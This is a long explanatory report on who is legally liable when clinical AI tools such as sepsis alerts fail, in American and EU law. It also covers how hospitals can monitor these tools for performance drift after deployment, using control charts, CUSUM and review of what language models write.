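The standard of care can also change. FDA clearance, recommendations from medical societies and widespread use could help persuade a court that competent doctors now follow a certain kind of tool. Etkin and Joralemon write that legal scholars think doctors may eventually commit malpractice by not consulting such a tool. According to Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, older decision support helped hospitals prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so refusing new tools could come to look like a harmful decision. The change will probably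 be slow, because many courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority, even an old-fashioned one. Hundreds of hospitals run a sepsis alert, but this is weak evidence of a new standard if their doctors dismiss most of the alerts.

### What mock jurors decided

Jurors may not follow the scholars' reasoning. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had received treatment advice from an AI. They assigned less liability to doctors who gave standard care and to doctors who accepted the AI's advice, even when the AI had recommended non-standard care. If real jurors think the same way, using AI only for confirmation gives doctors less legal protection than the scholars suggest.

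Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment whose scenario is closer to a missed alert. More than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing an abnormality, which in one of the two cases was bleeding in the brain. The researchers varied what participants heard about AI.

| What participants heard about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
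|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and its "normal" results are sometimes wrong, with the rate | One-third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The large jump when the AI had found the bleed is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 56% and 50% could be, because each of the five groups had at most about 260 people. An AI that misses the same thing as the doctor therefore gives the doctor little protection by itself. Telling jurors how often the AI errs protects the doctor more. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests this may be because people otherwise assume that AI gets everything right.

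In the kidney-stone case, the tool and the doctor both missed the sepsis, so the middle two rows are the relevant ones. But the lawyers could cite very different error rates for the same tool. In the silent test in Boston, about 1.5% of the patients without an alert had sepsis, which the defence would quote to show that it was reasonable to feel reassured. The tool also missed 38% of the patients who had sepsis, which the patient's lawyer would quote to show that no careful doctor would rely on it. Jurors need to hear both figures because both are correct.

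How a doctor uses the tool also affects whether people hold the doctor liable. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had called a brain scan normal although the AI had flagged it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% held the radiologist liable if the scan had been read only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with its result. Recording a judgement before seeing a model's list of diagnoses may therefore protect doctors in court and help them avoid anchoring on wrong advice.

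These experiments are limited because participants read short descriptions instead of hearing days of conflicting expert evidence, and none of the cases involved a sepsis alert. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury hears them. But lawyers settle cases based on what they expect juries to decide, so jurors' attitudes influence settlement payments.

### The claim against the hospital

The patient can hold the hospital liable for its staff's mistakes or for its own. An employer is responsible for its employees' negligence at work, so if the hospital employs the night doctor, the patient needs to prove only the doctor's malpractice. Most nurses are employees, but many American hospital doctors are independent contractors. The hospital may still be responsible for a contractor if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably believed this. The man with the kidney stone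 did not choose his night doctor and could well have assumed that the hospital employed the doctor.

A claim that the hospital itself was negligent concerns how it chose, set up and ran the tool. Hospitals already have a duty to check doctors' competence before letting them treat patients, and periodically afterwards. A patient's lawyer could argue that hospitals owe patients similar care when they buy software that influences treatment. American courts have not yet settled this, but they have been reluctant to make hospitals supervise each treatment decision as doctors make it, so a duty to check every score is unlikely.

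In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a New Mexico appeals court considered whether a hospital had to investigate the safety of jaw implants that a surgeon had chosen. It refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for a defective implant but left open whether the hospital had been negligent. The judges worried that an investigation might cost a lot and add little to safety, since the hospital would duplicate the FDA's work with far less data.

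That concern is much weaker for a sepsis tool. An implant has the same design in every hospital, but a sepsis score's accuracy varies between hospitals, and the FDA does not test it on each hospital's patients. If a hospital never tested the tool on its own patients, the patient can reasonably argue that the hospital was careless, particularly if other hospitals routinely do such testing. The Joint Commission's guidance would support that argument.

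The threshold would get close attention. The Boston data suggest that a hospital that chooses a threshold of 25 may well miss more than a third of its sepsis cases. That does not make the choice negligent, because a lower threshold would bring more false alerts. The hospital's best defence is a record of how clinicians compared the options. Its position would be weaker if it had kept the developer's starting value without examining it, and weaker still if its own test had shown poor results on that ward and it had changed nothing.

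Liability also depends on the hospital's instructions. If its policy told staff to screen for sepsis only when an alert appeared, the absence of an alert was in effect an instruction not to test, and much of the blame would shift from the doctor to the hospital.

The patient must still prove that a better decision by the hospital would have prevented the injury. He could show that a threshold of 15 would have triggered an alert at 10 pm. The hospital could answer that its doctors dismissed nine out of ten alerts, so this one would probably have made no difference. That defence might succeed on causation, but the hospital would be admitting to the jury that its staff ignored its safety system.

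Stanford HAI expects tools that rely on a person to create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because lawyers can trace the error to how people used the tool. It also expects a poor, opaque model to attract fewer lawsuits than a better, more explainable one, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. If so, the risk of lawsuits would push hospitals towards software whose failures are hard to investigate, which would be bad for patients.

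### The claim against the developer

The patient could argue that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. The closest decided case on negligence involved software that nobody called AI. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the Alabama Supreme Court (2023) considered the death of Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of an inherited heart defect. Sampson went to a clinic that licensed a screening programme from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests, and HeartWise entered the measurements into its software, which classed each result as normal or abnormal. The report classed his heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that the nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died about two weeks later of a heart condition he had been born with.

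The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. The licence left "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" to the clinic, so the doctors were responsible for interpreting the scans, making a diagnosis and referring the patient to a specialist. Developers often cite the case for this point, and Hogan Lovells recommends such contract terms as a defence.

The decision protects developers less than it may appear to. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules. Sampson's widow lost partly because she had not claimed that the data entry or the rules were wrong, and her complaint never alleged that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently. Her own expert witness said he was not criticising HeartWise, since the programme was meant for people in their fifties and the clinic should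 not have used it for a 29-year-old.

The Alabama Supreme Court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise, which rested on marketing that described the screening as comprehensive. One judge dissented on this point because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about the screening from his sister. The ruling shows that a developer's contract with a clinic does not protect it from claims based on its advertising. The court also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors back to the lower court.

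In the kidney-stone case, the patient's lawyer should therefore allege a fault in the tool itself. The developer might have trained the model on too few patients with urinary infections, or an update might have stopped it from reading one of the laboratory values. An expert would have to prove the fault and show that a model without it would have raised an alert.

### Whether software is a product

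Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for injuries the product causes, even if the company took all possible care. The patient must prove a defect, the injury and a causal link, but not negligence. The defect can be in the design, manufacture or warnings. Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy should be the same, so a patient would usually challenge the sepsis tool's design or warnings.

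These rules developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply them to standalone software. For health software, courts usually reason that the program provides information or a service and a doctor makes the decision. Hogan Lovells reports that plaintiffs increasingly challenge this reasoning, especially when the software is part of a device or its seller markets it as influencing clinical outcomes.

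The challenge has been most successful against chatbots that the public uses directly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida held in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a design-defect claim, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Etkin and Joralemon describe similar claims against OpenAI, beginning with a wrongful-death suit filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They also describe a suit that Kentucky's attorney general brought against Character Technologies in January 2026.

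These cases help a hospital patient only indirectly, because the chatbot's users got its advice without a doctor involved, whereas a sepsis alert goes to professionals. However, the FDA regulates sepsis alerts as medical devices, which makes it harder for their developers to argue that they sell a service. The developer of a literature tool that qualifies as Non-Device CDS has a better chance with that argument, because the tool looks much more like a reference book.

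### Warning the doctor

Even if the tool is a product, the developer can invoke the learned intermediary doctrine against a claim that it failed to warn the patient. American courts developed the doctrine for drugs. A drug company does not have to warn each patient about side effects if it adequately warns the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. Malpractice and informed-consent law then govern what the doctor tells the patient.

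Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect developers whose AI works behind a clinician, for example by suggesting a dose in the health record. It cannot protect a company whose chatbot advises patients directly, because there is no intermediary.

The doctrine fits clinical AI badly even when a doctor is involved. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* explains that the doctrine assumes the doctor can evaluate the product's risks, but a doctor on a busy ward is less able than the developer to notice when a language model has invented its evidence. *Beyond Automation* makes a similar point about systems whose behaviour an individual clinician cannot reconstruct or verify.

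A developer's warning about the limits of a sepsis alert may never reach the doctor who relies on it. The developer might tell the hospital's software committee that the tool misses four in ten cases at a threshold of 25, while the night doctor knows only that no alert appeared. The patient would argue that the developer should have put the warning where doctors could see it. The developer would reply that it told the hospital, which was responsible for training its staff. ONC's repeal of the source information rules will soon let developers withhold such figures, but a developer that does so weakens its own defence.

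This defence also conflicts with one of the FDA's reasons for regulating sepsis alerts, that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice. A developer would have to persuade a jury that a clinician in this position was a well-informed intermediary.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can block a patient's claim over a medical device altogether, depending on how the device reached the market. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids states to impose device safety requirements that differ from the FDA's or add to them, and the Supreme Court counts court judgments as state requirements.

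| Route to market | Can the patient sue the developer under state law? |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Mostly not, after *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court blocked claims about a heart catheter |
| 510(k) clearance, such as Bayesian Health's sepsis tool | Generally yes, after *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), because clearance rests on equivalence to an older device |
| De Novo, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore | Unsettled; the FDA reviews safety and sets special controls, but less strictly than for premarket approval |
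| Non-Device CDS | Yes, as far as this provision is concerned, because it covers only devices |

Nearly all AI devices have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, so preemption would rarely protect a developer of hospital software. If the tool in the kidney-stone case had such a clearance, the patient could still argue that its design was defective. The FDA's decision would not end the case, though it might sway a jury in the developer's favor.

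### How contracts shift the cost

A contract between the hospital and the developer determines how they share the cost, but it does not bind a patient who never signed it. Three kinds of clause matter most. A disclaimer states that the tool only assists clinicians, who make every decision. A liability cap limits what the developer must pay the hospital, often to about a year's fees. An indemnity commits one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

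In a doctor's opinion column, *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026) describes clicking "I agree" on such terms without reading them and calls them "the most honest risk disclosures in digital health". The column does not survey contracts, but its advice to read the terms is sound.

Suppose a jury awards the man with the kidney stone $3 million. It assigns 70% of the fault to the hospital, including its employed doctor, and 30% to the developer. In a state where the patient can collect the whole award from any one defendant, he collects it from the hospital, which then tries to recover the developer's $900,000 share.

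| What the contract provides | Hospital finally pays | Developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about liability | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| A cap of $200,000 on what the developer owes the hospital | $2.8 million | $0.2 million |
| The hospital indemnifies the developer against claims from clinical use | $3 million | Nothing |

State law varies, and a court may refuse to enforce an unfair clause, but the example shows why the hospital's lawyers should read the contract before the committee adopts the tool. The hospital should try to remove any promise to indemnify the developer for faults in the model, and should ask the developer to indemnify the hospital for them instead. It should also require the developer to preserve the software version and the scores after an incident, because neither the hospital nor the patient can prove what the tool did without them.

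A small company may be unable to pay an indemnity, so the hospital should ask for proof of insurance. It should also check whether its own malpractice policy covers decisions that staff make with the tool. Some developers accept more responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries its system causes. That is a useful sign of confidence, but the software does one well-defined task, and the risk would be much harder to price for a language model that answers any question about a chart.

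### The dispute over accountability

Provider groups argued to the FDA in the autumn of 2026 that developers should be held responsible because they are best equipped to evaluate the tools, Vaidya reports. The agency received more than 500 comments on its generative AI paper that autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Hospital Association (2025) had already asked the agency for risk-based standards that would make developers measure and evaluate their devices after deployment. The FDA cannot rewrite state malpractice law, but its requirements would influence what courts expect of a careful developer.

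Developers point to the clinician's final judgement in their contracts and marketing. Hogan Lovells advises them to describe AI as an adjunct to independent medical decision-making. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model providers and health systems, asked the FDA to consider, when judging risk, whether a qualified person reviews an output before any clinical action is taken.

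Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups in which 18 American and European surgeons generally agreed that they were ultimately responsible. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect, but some wanted manufacturers to share it when a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgical society's white paper, adds that developers could be liable for inadequate validation or for failing to disclose that a tool was untested in certain patients.

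The developers' argument is reasonable when a doctor has time to read a list of diagnoses and open its sources. It is weaker when the doctor is unlikely to notice the error. Clinicians in the Kenyan study rejected only 42% of the harmful advice they received, and when a patient triggers no alert, they have nothing to review. In the kidney-stone case the doctor is still to blame, because the fever and heart rate were on the screen. The developer should be responsible for the model and for what it disclosed about it, and the hospital for the threshold and the staffing, because that is what each controls.

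Some scholars would assign liability according to how independently the tool works. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* describes a proposal that makers of autonomous AI should be liable for harm when clinicians use it properly and as labelled, while clinicians remain liable when they use assistive AI whose output they can evaluate independently. This division works well for software that diagnoses eye disease on its own. A sepsis alert fits neither category, because a clinician decides what to do but cannot easily evaluate the score.

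Others propose no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays patients for injuries caused by their care without proof that anyone was negligent. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) argues that clinicians will not catch most of an AI's errors, especially if their hospital has told them that it performs better than they do. A patient could then find it very hard to prove that the clinician was negligent or to identify which of the companies that made the software was at fault. New Zealand has a no-fault scheme for treatment injuries, and the United States has one for vaccine injuries.

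No-fault compensation would spare the man with the kidney stone years of litigation, though he would still have to show that the delay caused his kidney failure. The main objection is that a hospital that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to test its tools. A fund could charge more to developers and hospitals with worse records, but that requires good data on what went wrong. Congress or the states would have to create the scheme, so for now a hospital buying software has to plan for lawsuits.

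### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a company sells it on a device or provides it online. Member states must bring the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after that date, so a sepsis alert sold earlier remains under the 1985 directive until a substantial update makes it in effect a new product.

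A patient with the same injury in a Dutch hospital would have to prove that the tool was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed case would not be enough to prove a defect, because no sepsis alert detects every case. He might succeed by showing that the tool performed much worse than the developer claimed in its instructions.

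The Directive makes claims easier to prove, though *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* overstates the change by describing the new rules as removing the need to prove a specific algorithmic defect. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the patient shows that what it presumes is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

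Developers cannot exclude their liability to the patient by contract, so a disclaimer like HeartWise's would not defeat a claim under the Directive. They can also be liable for defects caused after sale by their updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or authorised representative. A hospital that builds its own alert, or substantially modifies someone else's, may count as the manufacturer.

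National law, not the Directive, still governs a doctor's malpractice and a hospital's careless use of a sound product. *Beyond Automation* emphasises that product defects, organisational failures and professional fault have different legal bases and need separate assessment. The European Commission proposed rules to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew them in 2025. A Dutch patient might therefore find it easier to win against the developer than against the hospital.

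Great Britain still follows its own law based on the 1985 directive, under which the status of standalone software is uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the first claims naming AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. Doctors' misuse of AI has also led to referrals to the General Medical Council, which licenses and can discipline doctors.

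European hospitals should keep the tool's logs for longer than the six months the AI Act will require, because under the Directive a patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the developer's identity. By then, the logged score from 10 pm may be the only evidence of whether the tool failed or worked as its maker described.

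## Monitoring performance after deployment

A test before launch shows how well a tool worked on the patients seen during the test. Drift is any later change in patients, data or practice that alters the tool's performance. The hospital has to keep repeating its pre-launch measurements to detect drift.

### How tools drift

Some drift comes from the data feed. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts on clinical AI. One had worked in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. The system was not an AI tool, but a sepsis score that used its results would have been unreliable for the same six months. A new laboratory analyser or a renamed record field can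 cause similar but smaller problems.

A tool's performance can also change because the hospital's patients change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the original Epic sepsis model because the model, though unchanged, was producing spurious alerts as Covid-19 changed the mix of patients, according to a 2021 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Data can change meaning when clinicians change what they do. If a hospital starts ordering a lactate test for every patient with a fever, a lactate order no longer suggests that a doctor suspects sepsis, and a model that learned to treat it as a sign of suspicion will raise too many alerts. A clinical informaticist told Owens and colleagues that the predictions at one institution always drift. They vary with the seasons and even within the week, because staff get more done on a Monday than on a Friday. New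 policies and quality campaigns add to the drift.

Clinicians' use of a tool can change even if its accuracy does not. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts with two commercial tools that read chest X-rays. Four qualified readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' findings on 180 old X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the tools stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues suggest the rise may be a sign of growing automation bias. The readers may instead have learned when the tool was reliable. The study did not measure whether the accepted findings were correct, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

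Some tools perform poorly from launch rather than drifting later. Conteh and colleagues describe a tool for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays whose AUC was above 0.95 on public datasets and about 0.70 in live use. Over 19 weeks, the live AUC varied only between 0.66 and 0.74. Nearly all the loss had happened by launch, so a hospital that looked only for change would have recorded the tool as stable. Monitoring therefore needs a minimum acceptable level of performance as well as a baseline.

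### What to track and how often

The intervals in this table would suit a sepsis alert that appears about 50 times a week. A busier hospital could shorten some of them.

| What to track | Measure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Missing or implausible values; age of the latest laboratory result | Daily, by automatic check |
| Alert volume | Alerts per 1,000 patient-days | Weekly |
| Accuracy | PPV from reviewed alerts; share of known sepsis cases that the tool flagged | Weekly, judged over about eight weeks |
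| Calibration | Predicted against observed risk | Every three months |
| Subgroup results | PPV and sensitivity by age, sex, race, ethnicity and ward | Yearly for small groups, more often for large ones |
| Clinician response | Alerts answered within the agreed time; true and false alerts dismissed | Monthly |
| Patient outcomes | Time to antibiotics; deaths | Monthly for antibiotics, yearly for deaths |

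Input checks and alert counts are the fastest signals because they do not depend on a diagnosis. A count of 50 alerts typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance (the square root of 50), so a jump to 75 in one week is almost certainly not due to chance. Dividing the count by patient-days prevents a rise in alerts caused by higher occupancy from being mistaken for a fault in the tool.

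Calibration can be checked directly in tools that show a percentage. If a tool gave 500 patients an average risk of 10% and 80 of them had the event, it now understates the risk. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so the analyst can instead check whether the share of patients with sepsis in each score band still matches the share in the silent trial.

Clinician response needs to be measured separately, because a score can stay accurate after staff have stopped responding to its alerts. Deaths are a poor early warning because they are few and have many other causes. Longer waits for antibiotics are likely to show up sooner than a rise in deaths.

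### Telling a decline from chance

Suppose that 20% of alerts were correct in the silent trial, and that one week after launch only 12% are. Before calling in the developer, the analyst needs to know how much a weekly figure varies by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

Standard error = √(PPV × (1 − PPV) / number of alerts)

If a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 20% and produces 50 alerts a week, the standard error of its weekly PPV is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. A fall of eight points, to 12%, is only 1.4 standard errors. A tool whose true PPV is still 20% will have a weekly PPV of 12% or lower about one week in ten.

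Over eight weeks there are 400 alerts, and the standard error shrinks to two percentage points. A fall to 12% is then a drop of four standard errors, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such periods, so the analyst should investigate.

A control chart applies this reasoning every week:

1. Draw a centre line at the baseline PPV, here 20%.
2. Draw limits three standard errors above and below it, here at about 37% and 3%.
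3. Plot each week's PPV.
4. Investigate any point outside the limits, and any run of eight points on the same side of the centre line.

Wide limits make false alarms rare but delay the detection of real changes. If the true PPV fell to 12% and stayed there, a weekly point would drop below the lower limit only about once in 75 weeks. The rule about runs would usually detect the change after about 11 weeks. Limits of two standard errors would detect it sooner but raise a false alarm roughly every 20 weeks.

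Small subgroups take much longer to judge. A group with a tenth of the alerts has five a week, so its PPV still has a standard error of about five percentage points after three months and about 2.5 after a year. A hospital that checks many small groups every month will mostly find differences due to chance.

### The CUSUM method

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small amounts of evidence from week to week, so it detects a modest, lasting decline sooner than a chart that judges each week separately. It tests for a specific change, such as a fall in positive predictive value (PPV) from 20% to 12%.

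1. Give each correct alert a score of −0.51, the natural logarithm of 0.12/0.20. The score is negative because correct alerts are less likely if the suspicion is true.
2. Give each false alert a score of +0.095, the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.80.
3. At the end of each week, add that week's scores to the running total.
4. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise a long period of good results would hide a new decline.
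5. Investigate when the total passes a limit chosen in advance, here 5.

With invented results, six weeks might look like this:

| Week | Correct alerts out of 50 | Week's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.12 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.09 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 4 | +2.33 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 6 | +1.12 | 4.48 |
| 6 | 6 | +1.12 | 5.60 |

None of these weeks fell below the control chart's 3% limit, but the CUSUM passed its limit of 5 in the fifth week of the decline. It takes about that long on average to detect a fall of this size, and its false alarms would be years apart. A lower CUSUM limit would detect the decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

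With this simple version, a change in the patients can look like a change in the tool. Luis and colleagues used a risk-adjusted CUSUM, which accounts for each patient's age and sex. They used a set of baseline X-rays to estimate how likely each tool was to report a given finding in a given patient. They then scored each new output against that estimate to test whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. Suppose a tool would normally report a finding in 5% of 30-year-olds and 40% of 80-year-olds. In the test for doubled odds, a positive result adds 0.64 to the total for a 30-year-old but only 0.36 for an 80-year-old, in whom it is less surprising.

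The limit for each finding was the level that about 5% of 5,000 simulated runs of a stable tool would cross. Both tools' outputs stayed stable for most findings. A separate check compared each X-ray with the others to find unusual ones. There were few, and most had image-quality problems that staff could correct.

The study was a simulation on past X-rays, and it adjusted only for age and sex. It tracked how often the tools reported findings, but a tool can report the same number of findings while getting more of them wrong. The results for inputs and outputs come from only one trust, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. A hospital should keep raw data long enough to investigate a slow decline.

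### Diagnoses that arrive late or never

PPV can be calculated only once staff know which alerts were correct. A 90-day readmission score cannot be checked for at least 90 days, so an eight-week average reflects the tool's performance several months earlier. Confirming a suggested diagnosis may have to wait for a biopsy, and some patients never have one, while others go to another hospital.

The easiest way to monitor a deployed tool is to track signals that need no diagnosis, such as its inputs, the number of alerts and the spread of scores. These signals can change without any loss of accuracy, as in a bad flu season, and can stay level while accuracy falls. Analysts can use them to decide when to look more closely.

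Reviewing charts gives an answer within days. If each chart takes ten minutes, reviewing 50 alerts a week takes a clinician more than eight hours. Reviewing a random 20 a week takes just over three hours, but the hospital then needs 20 weeks to review 400 alerts.

Missed cases take far longer to find. In the silent trial in Boston, about 1.5% of the patients without an alert had sepsis, so a clinician who read 300 of their charts would spend 50 hours finding four or five cases. A hospital can instead start from the patients it treated for sepsis and count how many the tool had flagged. This is quick, but it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

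### Alerts that prevent what they predict

An alert can be counted as false because it prompted staff to prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a tool predicts deterioration, meaning transfer to intensive care or death, and raises 400 alerts in eight weeks. Of these, 80 are for patients who would deteriorate without help. Staff prevent 32 of those events, so the analyst counts only 48 correct alerts, or 12%. The PPV appears to have fallen from 20% to 12%, the same fall that would signal a failing tool on the control chart.

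Retraining the model on these data could cause harm, because the model would learn that patients like those 32 are at low risk and might stop flagging them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful decisions to retrain.

Sepsis alerts can appear more accurate than they are, because the treatment they prompt helps the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Analysts therefore need to know how staff responded to each alert before interpreting a change in accuracy.

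| Remedy | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a random share of alerts | Shows what happens without the alert | Some patients miss a warning that might have helped; hiding 10% of 50 alerts a week takes almost a year to yield 250 |
| Measure only the alerts that staff dismissed | Needs no new data | Staff tend to dismiss alerts for patients who look well, so the PPV will look too low |
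| Count treatment as well as the event | Easy to automate | Unnecessary treatment makes a false alert look correct |
| Have clinicians judge the patient's risk from the chart as it stood at the time of the alert | Does not depend on what happened next | Takes clinicians' time, and reviewers will disagree |
| Adjust statistically for treatment | Uses every alert | Needs a statistician and good data on who received treatment and why |

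Hiding alerts from staff gives the clearest measure of performance, and it is reasonable when nobody knows whether the alert helps, as with many readmission scores. It is harder to defend for sepsis, where a missed warning could lead to a death. Most hospitals would probably do better to review a sample of charts each month and count how often staff acted on the alerts.

### Monitoring what a language model writes

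A language-model tool has no alert rate, and often no later diagnosis confirms its output, so the hospital has to keep checking the text. It can do this in four ways, each with a different weakness.

**Sampled expert review.** Clinicians grade a random sample of real answers with the rubric from the pre-launch test. This is the best measure of quality, but it is slow. If 1% of answers contain a harmful error, a clinician who reads 100 answers a month will find about one a month. Reliably detecting a rise to 2% takes about 800 answers, or eight months at that pace. Duke's Scout handled roughly 1,700 requests a week, so the sample would cover a small fraction of its answers.

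A second language model can grade every answer that a language-model tool gives. However, if the supplier updates the grader and the new version is more lenient, scores will rise even if the answers have not improved. The hospital should therefore regularly rerun the grader on a set of answers that clinicians have already graded.

**User rejections.** User ratings are easy to collect but few and uneven. In the hospital system that Unell and colleagues studied, users rated fewer than 2% of interactions, and registered nurses gave feedback much more readily than residents. If a new ward with many nurses starts using the tool, the rejection rate could change even though the model has not. Users may also reject a correct answer because they dislike its style or it does not suit their purpose.

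Unell and colleagues used these sparse ratings to train a simple classifier that predicts, before the model answers, whether the user will reject the answer. Tested on 19 weeks of new ratings and retrained each week, it had an AUC of 0.719. It did clearly better when it was given the user's department, the user's type of job and the model in use, as well as the wording of the question. GPT-4.1, asked to make the same prediction, was right at most 55% of the time, whereas always predicting acceptance was right 61% of the time. This result is not evidence against automated grading, because GPT-4.1 did not see the answers.

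A hospital could use such a classifier to send risky questions to expert reviewers. It would still need a random sample, because a sample of risky questions overstates how often the tool goes wrong.

**Fixed test sets.** The hospital keeps a set of real questions with agreed answers and reruns it after every change to the model, its instructions or its search step. A monthly rerun can also detect changes that the supplier did not announce. The analyst should compare the versions question by question, as well as by total score. If the old and new versions each fail ten of 500 questions but only two failures are the same, the totals match even though the new version fails eight questions that the old one passed.

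A fixed set of questions goes out of date as note templates, drugs and users' questions change. Replacing some of the questions each year keeps the set current, and keeping the rest allows comparison over time. The hospital should also log which model wrote each answer, since the system that Unell and colleagues studied sent questions to two models.

Hospitals need to track more than the quality of a tool's output. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and clinical documentation. They found that tools with good average quality could still make serious errors and require a lot of checking, and that workload, efficiency, use and safety did not consistently improve together. A hospital that records only how much staff use a tool could miss both the errors and the time staff spend correcting them.

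### How many hospitals monitor

In 2024, 58.1% of surveyed American hospitals with machine learning or other predictive models in their electronic health records monitored those tools, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which used the American Hospital Association's survey. A later review by Conteh and colleagues reports the figure as a share of American hospitals in a national sample, without mentioning that it covers only those with such models.

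*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the government's analysis of the same survey, found that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in their records evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch. About 58% did so for all or most of their models and 20% for some or a few, while 18% did not know. Huang and colleagues' figure almost certainly counts only the hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so it understates how many do any monitoring. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also included hospitals whose models ran outside the record, and found that 53.3% monitored most or all of their models.

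| Analysis of the 2024 survey | Hospitals counted | Share that monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | With machine learning or other predictive models in the record | 58.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | With predictive AI in the record | 79% at least some models; 58% all or most |
| Everson and colleagues | With predictive models in the record or outside it | 53.3% most or all |

Since 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their records, about 41% of all hospitals had it and monitored all or most of it.

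These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. The survey usually goes to a hospital's chief information officer, and a hospital that checks its models once a year can truthfully answer yes. One chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that their institution had gone from no monitoring to a check at least once a year. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan even at large academic centres, although their 21 interviews cannot show how common such plans are.

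Many hospitals also have no one clearly responsible for this work. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held several groups accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated committee (66%) or department leaders (60%). Owens and colleagues describe the likely result as a "responsibility vacuum", in which many professions take part but nobody takes responsibility for maintenance. In Huang and colleagues' data, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and these hospitals would not know whom to ask for help when a score drifted.

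Everson and colleagues found that 40.4% of hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models used generative AI in 2024, compared with 39.4% of other hospitals. A further 39.4% of hospitals in the first group planned to adopt it within a year, compared with 17.5% of the others.

The 2024 figures appear to be the latest national ones on monitoring, since Richwine and colleagues used the 2025 survey to study adoption, sources and uses. *Validation and Trust* (2026), a UPMC Enterprises survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, suggests that the problem persists. It reports gaps in validation, testing environments and the measurement of success.

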